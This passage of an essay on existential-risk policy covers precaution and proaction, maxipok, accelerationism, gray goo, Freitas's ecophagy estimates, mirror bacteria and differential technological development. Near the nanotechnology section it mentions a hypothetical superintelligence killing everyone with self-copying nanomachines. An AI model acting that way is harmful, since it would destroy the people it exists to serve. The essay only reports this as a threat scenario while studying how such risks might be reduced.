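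Max More also accused supporters of precaution of illegitimately shifting the burden of proof, though he shifted it himself, in the other direction. Maxipok places the burden on neither side, because the decision depends on comparing the risk of going ahead with the risk of holding back. This is fairer in principle, but the estimates are often so poor that whichever side has to prove its case will lose, so the outcome still depends on who bears the burden.

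### A disagreement among transhumanists

Both men helped write the Transhumanist Declaration, a statement of the movement's aims first drafted in 1998. Early versions said it would be tragic if technophobia and needless bans deprived people of the benefits of technology, and also tragic if intelligent life died out in a disaster involving advanced technologies. In March 2009 the board of Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association, adopted a new text, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (2009). It brought the movement round to Bostrom's view, at least on paper. The new text dropped the complaint about technophobia and gave serious risks their own point, which included the remark that "not all change is progress", as quoted in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity Plus and the Transhumanist Declaration*. Another point made the reduction of existential risks an urgent priority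 that deserved heavy funding.

In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), the sociologist Steve Fuller and the lawyer Veronika Lipinska turned More's advice for regulators into a political programme. They expected the dispute between precaution and proaction to displace the one between left and right. More had mostly wanted governments not to interfere, but Fuller and Lipinska wanted the state to encourage people to take risks for the sake of progress and to compensate those who were harmed. Compensation could work well when a drug trial goes wrong, but not after an existential disaster, which might leave nobody to pay or receive it.

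### Paralysis and ruin

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more damaging objection to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that, taken literally, the principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. A regulator who withholds a new medicine until its safety is beyond doubt protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Approving the medicine and withholding it both threaten health, so the principle rules out both. Sunstein thought people found it useful only because they noticed some dangers and overlooked others. A strict follower of Wingspread would have to reject all three policies in the table above.

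But Sunstein was willing to let governments take precautions against a catastrophic worst case when nobody could put a probability on it, as long as they considered the downsides of those precautions.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes on probability and risk, and four co-authors proposed limiting precaution to that exception. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) leaves ordinary dangers to cost-benefit analysis and reserves precaution for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that could spread through an entire system. Their main reason is that a small risk of ruin can look worth taking each time, but taking it often enough makes ruin almost certain. If the chance of ruin each time is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* times is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in 10,000, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 such gambles, 37% of surviving 10,000 and less than 1% of surviving 50,000.

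Taleb and his colleagues thought their rule covered genetically modified crops, because living things spread, but not nuclear power stations, because accidents stay fairly local. The claim about crops drew a lot of criticism, partly because conventional breeding also spreads new combinations of genes. A more general difficulty is that the formula also applies to inaction. Humanity faces some risk from plagues and asteroids every year, and a technology could end one of those risks that would otherwise recur indefinitely.

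Bostrom agreed with Sunstein's main point, that danger lies on every side, since he classed a permanent halt to technology as an existential disaster. He also agreed with Taleb that ruin is a different kind of loss, which ordinary benefits cannot offset. He and Taleb differ on risky technologies that reduce other risks. For example, a technology might carry a 1% chance of causing extinction but cut the chance of a fatal engineered plague from 5% to 2%. The total risk would fall from 5% to about 3%, so a follower of Bostrom's maxipok rule would build it unless differential development offered a safer order in which to build things, as he hoped. Taleb and his colleagues would ask its supporters to show that it could not cause ruin, which they could not do.

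### The argument moves to AI

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he called the precautionary principle deeply immoral and listed "existential risk" among the ideas he blamed for demoralizing society. He argued that slowing AI would cost lives, and he called deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented a form of murder. More's proactionary principle, by contrast, had allowed restrictions in proportion to the danger.

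Andreessen's manifesto drew on effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose supporters wanted AI and other technologies to advance as fast as possible. Its founder posted as Beff Jezos until *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, who ran the company Extropic. The movement's name mocks effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, presented the two sides as accelerationists and AI safety researchers who follow the precautionary principle. Some transhumanists welcomed the movement, and Turing Church published *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* in 2023.

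According to Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the two sides wanted much the same future and would sit about an inch apart on a five-foot map of ideologies. If that is right, they disagree mostly about whether speed endangers that future. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* described both philosophies as a thin veneer over Silicon Valley's usual impulses.

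In another footnote, Bostrom made a point similar to Andreessen's about lost lives. He considered the view that a good posthuman future should include a large share of the people alive today. On that view, he wrote, the 150,000 deaths each day are part of an existential disaster already under way. An accelerationist can therefore accept maxipok and still favor speed, because the rule depends on what one counts as an okay outcome.

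In *The rise of AI*, the British futurist David Wood (2023) complained that More's 2023 article on existential risk and "existential opportunity" seemed to leave humanity with only two choices, to stop advanced AI or to hurry towards it. Elsewhere Wood suggests that some developers become reckless when they think of the 100,000 deaths from ageing for each day of delay. He would rather attack ageing with biotechnology and existing kinds of AI, which would save many of the same lives without superintelligence. It is unclear whether that would work as quickly, but the possibility weakens the claim that caution about superintelligence must mean losing all those lives.

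By 2025 both positions had powerful backers. In February, US Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The statement places the burden of proof where the Wingspread signatories did. But it covers only one technology, whose worst outcome is extinction, so it is closer to the rule Taleb and his colleagues proposed.

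In January 2026 More and Yudkowsky debated AI online with two other transhumanists, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. All four had been active on the Extropians mailing list around the turn of the century, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). The announcement, *AI and Human Change*, described Yudkowsky as calling for a global halt and More as defending the proactionary principle.

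Their choice of rule probably matters less than their estimates of the risk. Yudkowsky does not need the precautionary principle, since he thinks building superintelligence would likely end in disaster. If More shared that estimate, his sixth clause would allow severe restrictions, because the harm would be both probable and extreme. If Yudkowsky thought the risk was one in a billion, he would have little reason to call for a halt. The rules give different answers mainly when people believe a risk is real but cannot say how large it is.

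### Whether survival is enough

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi of the research group Forethought make a newer criticism of maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They accept that the long future matters enormously, but deny that avoiding existential disaster is the only good way to improve it.

In one thought experiment, small terrorist groups could kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% worse at every later time. A 5% loss is too small to count as an existential disaster, so a follower of maxipok has to support the world government.

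MacAskill and Assadi split the value of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people avoid it. With *b* for carrying on as before and *x* for the new action, the gain is:

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

The first part is the gain from a better chance of survival, and the second is the change in the value of the future if humanity survives. If the future is worth 100 without the world government, the first part is 0.01 × 100, or 1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5, so the world is 4 points worse off. The government would be worth having if the original risk were above 5%. Similarly, in the table of three policies, if the restrictions under Guard made the long future 5% worse, Develop would again score higher than Guard, by about 9,595 to 9,464.

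The example would not count against maxipok if possible futures were all either nearly worthless or nearly perfect, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Bostrom has argued in its support that any sufficiently good civilization may drift towards the best one over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments.

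Another possible defence of maxipok is that value has an upper limit, so any large and happy civilization comes close to the maximum. But there seems to be no similar limit on how bad suffering can make a future. If so, survival itself might be a poor bet, which would count against maxipok.

Or the best use of resources might be so much better than all others that the others have little value by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but think that even if it is true, Dichotomy still fails, because different groups might divide up space, with some using their share superbly and others wasting it. The future could then have 30% or 60% of its possible value, and people today might be able to change that percentage slightly.

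Their argument also requires such small changes to last. They argue that AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves and checking each copy against the original, and that settlers might be able to hold a star system against much stronger attackers. They think some permanent arrangement of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. Much of their case depends on this estimate, which is a judgement rather than a calculation.

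The best replies came from readers of the summary, *Against Maxipok*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. One objected that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false, and that people should judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules they might realistically use. On this view, a single counterexample does not settle the comparison. The same reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent arrangements that lead away from the best futures would destroy over 90% of those futures' value and so already count as existential disasters. Another reader pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

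The first reader is right about Bostrom's wording, but the example is still awkward for Bostrom because he supports an international security system. Maxipok gives a reason to avoid a version of that system so repressive that it would be an existential disaster, but no reason to avoid one that is permanently and moderately bad. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise a related political worry in *Democratising Risk*, where they criticize a school of thought in which the duty to secure an immensely valuable future can justify exceptional actions.

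The point about agreement between states is harder to answer, because even an imperfect rule is worth something if rival governments can agree on it. But they would have to build institutions to carry out their agreement, and those institutions might themselves become permanent.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has worked with Forethought, had already suggested adding a second aim to maxipok in *Beyond Maxipok*. This was to help the world towards "good reflective governance", in which people can think carefully about what they want from the future, without yet committing to one way of doing it. MacAskill and Assadi suggest, more concretely, that major treaties, such as those on space resources, should need explicit renewal. This resembles the review trigger that More added in 2005. Their imaginary world government might do much less damage if its powers lapsed unless people renewed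 them, but a government strong enough to stop every terrorist might also be strong enough to ignore the deadline.

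## Nanotechnology, active shields and why the worry faded

Bostrom wrote most of his 2002 remedies with hostile self-replicating machines in mind, and he had been looking for a defence against them for years. In August 1997 he asked a mailing list whether anyone knew of work on the feasibility of active shields against a nanotechnological enemy. Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, suggested immune systems and pointed out that flesh-eating bacteria were not a widespread threat.

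### Assemblers, accidents and attacks

The idea of these machines comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). His "assembler" would build almost any structure, given a design, some simple chemicals and a supply of energy. An assembler given its own design would be a replicator, and its numbers could keep doubling. After thirty doublings, one machine would become about a billion.

Living things copy themselves too, but only with the materials that evolution gave them. Drexler thought that machines made of better materials could outcompete them. Artificial "plants" with leaves like solar cells might crowd out real ones, and tough artificial "bacteria" might reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Enthusiasts named this the "gray goo problem" to stress that a replicator able to wipe out all life might be less interesting than crabgrass. The worry about self-copying machines is older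 than the name, and Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace it to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson.

Gray goo usually refers to an accident, and Bostrom ranked such accidents sixth on his list of ways to go extinct, well below deliberate misuse. Careful engineers can prevent an accident in many ways, such as avoiding self-replication, keeping the machines in sealed containers, making them depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or designing them so that almost any copying error stops them working. Somebody who wants to destroy the world will take none of these precautions. Bostrom added that military competition can blur the distinction between accident and misuse, since a state may accept a serious risk of accident to keep its weapons ready, as the nuclear powers do when they hold missiles on high alert.

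### Why attack looked easier than defence

A defender has to recognize every workable design and stop it everywhere, because an attacker needs to release only one working design once. Drexler observed that devastating the Earth with bombs would take masses of exotic hardware and rare isotopes, while a single speck made of ordinary elements could be enough to destroy all life. Inspectors would therefore have no uranium to track and no large factory to photograph.

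Timing also favours the attacker. Engineers can work out designs on a computer before anyone has built the first assembler, a practice Drexler called "design-ahead". In Bostrom's main scenario, plans for dangerous replicators are already on the internet when a leading laboratory finishes its assembler, and other laboratories are close behind because most of the research is public. A shield would take much longer to develop, test and deploy worldwide.

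These arguments rest on general principles and do not show how large the gap between offense and defense would be. Nobody had built either the nanotechnology weapons or the active shields.

Even a good defence against terrorists would leave the danger of war between states. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, examined this danger in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a 1997 Foresight conference. He borrowed two ideas from Cold War strategy: an arms race is unstable if a country gains a significant advantage by surging ahead of its rival, and a crisis is unstable if a country gains one by striking first. He thought that two roughly equal powers with assemblers would face both kinds of instability.

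The arms race would be unstable because production would grow exponentially. Gubrud supposed that a manufacturing system might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. If so, a country that started one hour after its rival would be four doublings behind and outnumbered 16 to 1. After a two-hour delay, the ratio would be 256 to 1. The gap would narrow once both sides began to run out of raw materials and energy, but the leading side might attack before then.

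Crises would be unstable because the opposing forces would mix. Huge numbers of small weapons would be at close range in the oceans and in orbit, which no country owns. An attacker could order all its weapons to fire at once, and the victim's warning could travel no faster than light. As the weapons became more crowded, a disabling strike would take less time.

Gubrud took seriously the possibility that nuclear deterrence might prevent such a war, but he expected nanotechnology to weaken deterrence. Cheap deep shelters could protect whole populations, swarms of interceptors could stop many missiles, and insect-sized saboteurs could disable others before launch. A country that feared this might respond by building hundreds of thousands of warheads. Gubrud concluded that states would eventually need "an integrated international security system". Bostrom, who thanked Gubrud for comments, called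 for one in almost the same words five years later.

Much of this depends on assemblers that are fast, general and available to several powers at about the same time. Gubrud admitted that early assemblers would probably be slower and need special facilities, and that an exact balance between rivals was unlikely. But he argued that advanced AI could create the same dilemmas even if assemblers proved unworkable, because a fully automated economy can build more of itself. His paper contains one of the earliest known uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence".

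### How an active shield would work

Drexler modelled his shield on white blood cells. Its nanomachines would have to tell dangerous replicators from living cells and harmless machines before attacking. He called the shield "active" to distinguish it from a fixed wall.

An active shield would have to cope with intelligent opponents who study it, so Drexler wanted engineers to run both sides of the arms race in the laboratory, inventing new replicators and defences against them, with AI systems doing much of the design work. Until the shield was ready, researchers would be allowed to use assemblers only inside small sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone tried to open them. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes a similar arrangement, in which people could try any small-scale experiment in a sealed laboratory but build only approved products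 outside.

The shield would have to be in place before the replicators appear, because they grow exponentially. A defence that arrives twenty doublings late faces about a million times as many of them. If the defenders copy themselves as fast as the attackers, they become a second population of replicators loose in the environment.

Bill Joy warned in his *Wired* essay that an active shield might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. John Marlow argued on a mailing list that a shield would be useless unless its weapons were superior to all others, so whoever controlled it would control the most powerful weapons in existence. A 2004 article on Nanotechnology Now described active shields as weapons of mass destruction run by non-human intelligences, and warned of computer error and malice.

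In another context, Drexler warned that states could use nanotechnology to fill the environment with tiny surveillance devices, and AI to listen to everyone without employing half the population as listeners. With robots to do the work, an oppressive state might no longer need its people at all. A worldwide shield would require much of the same equipment. Foresight Institute noted that those who carry out surveillance are often not monitored very well themselves.

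### What Freitas calculated

For fourteen years people argued about gray goo with almost no numbers. Weeks after Joy's essay appeared, Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, provided some figures in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He used the word "ecophagy" for the consumption of the living environment by machines, and asked how fast it could happen.

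Freitas put the shortest plausible copying time for replicators at about 100 seconds. At that rate, if copying speed were the only limit, replicators released in many places could in theory consume the biosphere in under three hours. Replicators released in one place and carried by the wind would need at least a month to spread around the world.

But the work would give off heat. Freitas assumed that turning living matter into diamond-like machinery would release about 100 megajoules for every kilogram built, roughly six times what the same weight of sugar gives off when it burns. The faster the machines worked, the hotter the Earth would become. He calculated the shortest possible time for the last doubling, in which the machines would consume the remaining half of the biosphere. In ordinary units, some of his results are:

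| Rise in the Earth's average surface temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| About 4°C | About 20 months |
| About 19°C | About 4 months |
| About 39°C | About 6 to 7 weeks |
| About 92°C, enough to boil water | About 12 days |

Freitas assumed that climate measurements would reveal the machines at once if they warmed the Earth by roughly 4°C. Machines that spread faster would be easier to notice, and satellites could look for hot spots much earlier. Machines slow enough to escape thermal detection would need many years, during which plants might grow back as quickly as the machines ate them. He thought replicators able to eat everything would be so hard to design that they were very unlikely to arise purely by accident.

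He also estimated that a shield would need around 10^21 microscopic monitors to examine every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Together they would have a volume of only 1,000 cubic metres and use about ten gigawatts, or 0.1% of the power people then generated. He preferred defenders that could not copy themselves and were made in advance and stored, which would partly meet the objection that a shield might turn into a plague.

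Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on cryptography, posted a response titled *Freitas on Gray Goo* on 13 May 2000. He thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often dealt in generalities, but said he had several concerns.

The calculation has obvious weak points. The heat limit assumes wasteful machines. With a process a thousand times more efficient, the last doubling could take about 17 minutes without boiling the oceans, though Freitas knew of no design that could do this. In one of his scenarios, airborne machines block out the sun, going from 1% dimming to complete darkness in only three and a half hours, though better dust monitors might give more warning. He also found deliberate attacks harder to deal with than runaway feeding. Defenders would benefit from preparation, from having only one job, and from machines being easier to break than to build.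 Once the attackers stopped multiplying and turned to destruction, only preparation would remain fully effective.

Freitas was less reassuring about gray goo than the many people who have cited him to dismiss it. He assumed that defenders would have technology as good as the attackers' and would already have deployed it. Bostrom worried about the years before such defences were in place, and Freitas's recommendations suggest that he shared this worry. Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that could forage for themselves, continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth from space, and a long research programme on defences.

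He did not want to stop nanotechnology altogether. Freitas and Merkle later argued that trying to block it would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups that might otherwise develop countermeasures.

### From replicators to nanoparticles

Drexler's circle tried to prevent accidents through voluntary rules, which could help only with people who wanted to be careful. After a workshop in 1999, the Foresight Institute drew up guidelines that ruled out building replicators able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment and discouraged designs that could evolve.

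Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, raised a more serious challenge. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that Drexler's assemblers could not work. To control a chemical reaction, he said, a machine would need tiny fingers to guide all the surrounding atoms at once, and that many fingers would not fit. Some atoms would also stick to the fingers and could not be released.

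Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a reactive molecule in the right place for an ordinary chemical reaction, much as the ribosome does when it builds proteins. Smalley answered that biological machinery of this kind works in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon. The exchange, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003, ended with Smalley accusing Drexler of frightening children. Smalley was right that nobody had explained in enough detail how to build such a machine. But his best-known objection did not prove that assemblers were impossible, because it addressed a mechanism that Drexler did not defend.

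In 2004 Drexler himself abandoned much of the gray goo scenario. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which he published with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that a nanotechnology industry would not need free-living replicators. Small machines fixed in place inside a desktop factory, supplied with special chemicals, power and instructions, could make parts for another factory. Production could still grow exponentially, but a single machine would not work outside the factory. Phoenix and Drexler still thought the technology was dangerous, because somebody could deliberately build a foraging replicator and the same factories could make ordinary weapons in enormous quantities.

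Official reviews were more skeptical. In July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported no evidence that self-replicating nanomachines would appear in the foreseeable future, and focused on the health effects of very small particles. The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) did not call molecular manufacturing impossible, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems. It suggested funding experiments that might connect the theory to physical results.

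By then "nanotechnology" mostly meant something else. A 1990 critique in the Whole Earth Review had already shown that chemists, engineers and Drexler used the word for different things. When governments began to spend heavily on nanotechnology after 2000, most of the money went to materials, electronics and medicine, and campaigners turned their attention to those fields. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, wrote that Joy's essay had introduced many watchdog groups to the dangers futurists talked about, and that one of them, the ETC Group, had called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. But the practical debate settled on whether particles in consumer products might harm people's health or the environment. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, in The New Atlantis, described this as the only question of nanotechnology policy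 on which a broad consensus seemed to be forming.

### Refuted, delayed or forgotten?

Researchers who studied existential risk were not persuaded by any of this at first. In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at a conference in Oxford to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers included these:

| Cause | Chance of killing at least a billion people | Chance of human extinction |
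|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |

The survey was small and informal, and the people at the conference were presumably more worried than most. Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, warned the same audience of a fast arms race leading to global war. The answers are still useful evidence of what specialists believed. Four years after Drexler had dropped the gray goo scenario, and two years after the National Research Council's report, respondents ranked nanotechnology weapons and AI as the joint most likely causes of extinction. They thought a nanotechnology accident was a tenth as likely as an attack to cause extinction. Bostrom still included molecular nanotechnology among the dangers in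 his 2013 paper.

So refutation explains only part of the decline in worry. Phoenix and Drexler removed the main reason to expect anyone to build free-living replicators for industry, and with it most of the danger of accidental gray goo, but nobody has similarly refuted the concerns about deliberate misuse or Gubrud's arms race.

Delay explains more of why the worry faded. In August 2003, Phoenix said there was very little doubt that the technology would arrive within three decades, and that it might take only ten years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). Ten years passed without a working assembler, though the three decades are not yet over. Some people had predicted that military nanotechnology would upset the balance of power even more than nuclear weapons, but Kosal found in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that this new class of weapons "remains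 to be realized".

When AI did arrive, attention shifted to it from nanotechnology. Interest in AI's dangers grew quickly after 2012, when neural networks began to improve fast, and after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI over the next century at one in ten and gave nanotechnology no separate figure. Some of the fear of nanotechnology survives as part of the fear of AI. In his 2022 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence killing everyone with tiny diamond-like machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, a scenario close to one Freitas had studied.

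Nanotechnology's delay and the move to AI are hard to separate as explanations, because researchers will leave a danger with no working examples for one that has them. If a laboratory had shown a crude assembler in 2013, as Phoenix thought possible, it is hard to believe that researchers would have dropped the subject.

Drexler now prefers to call molecular nanotechnology "atomically precise manufacturing", and parts of it exist. In 1989 Don Eigler at IBM began arranging single atoms with the tip of a microscope, and soon spelled out the company's name in 35 xenon atoms. Zyvex Labs sells a machine that removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface. In December 2025 an Australian company, Silicon Quantum Computing, reported a small quantum processor made by placing phosphorus atoms precisely in silicon. CBN Nano Technologies, in Canada, is trying to assemble molecules mechanically,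 as Drexler, Freitas and Merkle described. All of these groups use large, delicate instruments to make small amounts of a few materials. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that can copy itself. AI might speed up progress by helping with the design, but nobody has a good basis for saying by how much.

### Mirror bacteria

The worry about self-replicators returned in December 2024, this time in biology, when 38 researchers, including the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Greg Winter, warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, both would be reversed.

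Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, recognize their targets largely by shape, so many of them might fail to recognize or digest a mirror bacterium. If the bacterium could find enough food that has no handedness, it might spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The researchers thought no one could make such an organism for at least ten years, but they doubted that drugs or other countermeasures could protect whole ecosystems once it was loose.

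Mirror bacteria would be very like the tough artificial bacteria that Drexler described in 1986, and again a single release might be enough. But the case that they are possible is much stronger. Nobody has ever seen a diamond-like replicator, whereas ordinary bacteria already copy themselves, and the laws of chemistry work almost identically for mirror images. It is much less certain how well mirror bacteria would survive outside a laboratory, since they would have trouble using many common nutrients.

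The signatories' recommendation was close to Joy's. They said that scientists should not try to create mirror bacteria and that funders should not pay for such work. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Bostrom had thought it probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but relatively little is lost by giving up this research, because drug companies can make useful mirror-image molecules chemically, without a living mirror cell.

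Scientists at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 discussed which mirror-life research to restrict. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* that year that scientists were still far from being able to make mirror organisms, and that research on mirror molecules should continue. The mirror ribosome is the hardest case because it would make mirror-image proteins for medicine much easier to produce, but anyone trying to build a mirror bacterium would also need one.

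## Differential technological development: the argument and its difficulties

Differential technological development, the fourth recommendation in Bostrom's 2002 paper, is a policy for dangerous technologies that people would find much harder to give up than mirror bacteria. It aims to change when such a technology arrives and what arrives before it.

### The argument of 2002

Bostrom needed only a few paragraphs for the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

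1. If a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it.
2. A ban would almost certainly leak, at least in a world of many independent powers with limited surveillance, and when the technology needs no rare materials or large factories.
3. With some technologies a leak does tolerable harm, but with others a single breach could kill everyone.
4. People therefore cannot rely on bans alone for protection against the deadliest technologies.
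5. They can, however, influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order.
6. So they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies.

Bostrom's example of a tolerable violation of a ban was the secret production of ozone-destroying chemicals. One factory damages the ozone layer only a little, and inspectors have time to find it, whereas a self-replicating machine that gets loose once may leave no time to respond.

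His pessimism about bans was not new. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that prohibiting technology was "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age". The more original part of the argument concerns the order in which technologies are developed. In the book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, he suggests, the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that followed European contact.

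Bostrom gave the most detail about biotechnology. He wanted to promote research into vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them for as long as possible. The list has aged well, partly because everything he wanted to promote also helps against natural outbreaks, so a government that funds it does not have to predict who might release a disease, or whether anyone will. He also thought some technologies would help against many dangers at once, including information technology, surveillance and superintelligence.

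Many advances help attackers and defenders about equally. Bostrom considered these neutral for security, except when "countries we identify as responsible" make them and so increase their lead over potential enemies. He gave no test of responsibility, and most governments would judge themselves responsible. If two rivals both relied on the exception, each would rush to make such advances, and the result would be close to the arms race Gubrud described. The exception makes more sense if one responsible country already has a long lead and uses it to build defences.

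### The length of the gap

A simple formula shows what the policy could achieve. Suppose that a weapon becomes available and an adequate defence follows *T* years later. In between, there is a constant hazard *h* of disaster per year. The chance of a disaster before the defence arrives is:

1 − exp(−*hT*)

Here exp(−*hT*) is the chance of getting through the whole period safely. Nobody knows the true hazard of any such weapon, but with 2% a year as an illustration, the results are:

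| Years between weapon and defence | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 20 | 33% |
| 15 | 26% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 5 | 10% |

Halving the gap from 20 years to 10 cuts the risk from about 33% to about 18%, whether people finish the defence ten years sooner, delay the weapon by ten years, or do five years of each. Cutting the hazard to 1% a year over the full 20 years also reduces the risk to about 18%.

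If the defence comes first, there may be no gap. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the codes in common use, so cryptographers have been designing new ones before anyone has built such a machine. Even so, they have less time than it seems, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and decode them once the machine exists.

Under the formula, a general slowdown in science may also achieve little. If the weapon and the defence depend on the same discoveries, delaying those discoveries by ten years postpones both and leaves the gap at 20 years, so the danger begins ten years later but is no smaller.

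This picture leaves out a good deal. For example, the hazard will probably rise as knowledge and equipment spread. If it climbs steadily from zero to 4% a year over the 20 years, because laboratories everywhere are getting cheaper, the total risk is still about 33%. In this case, hastening the defence by ten years cuts the risk to about 10%, because it removes the most dangerous years, while delaying the weapon by ten years removes the safest years and cuts the risk only to 26%. If the hazard depends instead on how long the weapon has been available, hastening and delaying are equally useful again.

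Economic growth may change the hazard too. *The Returns to Science* describes models in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology, and societies care more about safety as they get richer. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth can raise the risk in each year but lower the total, because people become rich enough to pay for safety sooner. For example, ten years at an annual risk of 3% carry a total risk of about 26%, compared with 33% for 20 years at 2%. Faster growth only helps in this way if money can buy an adequate defence.

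*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risks, which accumulate for as long as people stay in a dangerous situation, from step risks, which people run once, when they make a transition. The first atomic bomb test was a step risk. Delay alone would not have made it safer, though physicists could have used the time to check their calculations.

This kind of learning can make delay more valuable than the formula implies. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a developer who learns how dangerous an irreversible technology is both by developing it further and by waiting. Waiting delays the benefits, which matters to anyone impatient for them, but the developer can still stop if bad news arrives in the meantime.

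### How the idea developed

Later writers extended the idea beyond technology. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers concerned with AI risk, proposed "differential intellectual progress", according to a history of the term written for Convergence Analysis, a research group. They thought a good outcome from advanced AI would also depend on solving problems in decision theory and the theory of value, which are not technologies in the usual sense. *Differential intellectual progress*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, points out that the ability to build an AI is enough to produce a dangerous one, but a safe one also requires a theory of how to make it safe.

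Brian Tomasik went further, tentatively suggesting that the social sciences and cosmopolitan attitudes be advanced relative to technology as a whole. Convergence Analysis then proposed the term "differential progress" for putting any risk-reducing development ahead of risk-increasing ones, with the spread of democracy as a possible example. This idea is so broad that it is hard to disagree with but also hard to use. Bostrom had mentioned peace and democratic traditions in 2002, but as worthy goals outside technology.

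Bostrom kept to the narrower version. Wen (2024), in *Differential technology development*, quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that answers the worry that somebody will eventually build any feasible technology. Bostrom wrote that it still matters who builds it, when and in what circumstances. Many people, including Sandberg, date the idea to that book, although Bostrom had published it twelve years earlier.

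Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argued that there may be a level of technology at which civilization will almost certainly be devastated if people go on governing themselves roughly as they do now. It also reworded his 2002 definition of differential technological development, replacing slowing the "implementation" of dangerous technologies with slowing their "development". A government could slow implementation by permitting research and holding back the product, but to slow development it has to intervene in the research itself.

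### Making it a policy

*Differential technology development* (2022) turned Bostrom's remarks into a proposal for governments and funders. Jonas Sandbrink and Hamish Hobbs wrote it with Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Sandberg, and most of the five were at Oxford. They observed that efforts at responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. They wanted policymakers to consider how technologies affect each other, and to use those effects by changing when each technology is developed relative to the others.

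They distinguished three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from another technology. Coal power, for example, warms the climate. Carbon capture is a safety technology, because it modifies the power station. Flood barriers are a defensive technology, because they protect people without changing the power station. Solar panels are a substitute, because they provide electricity with less risk.

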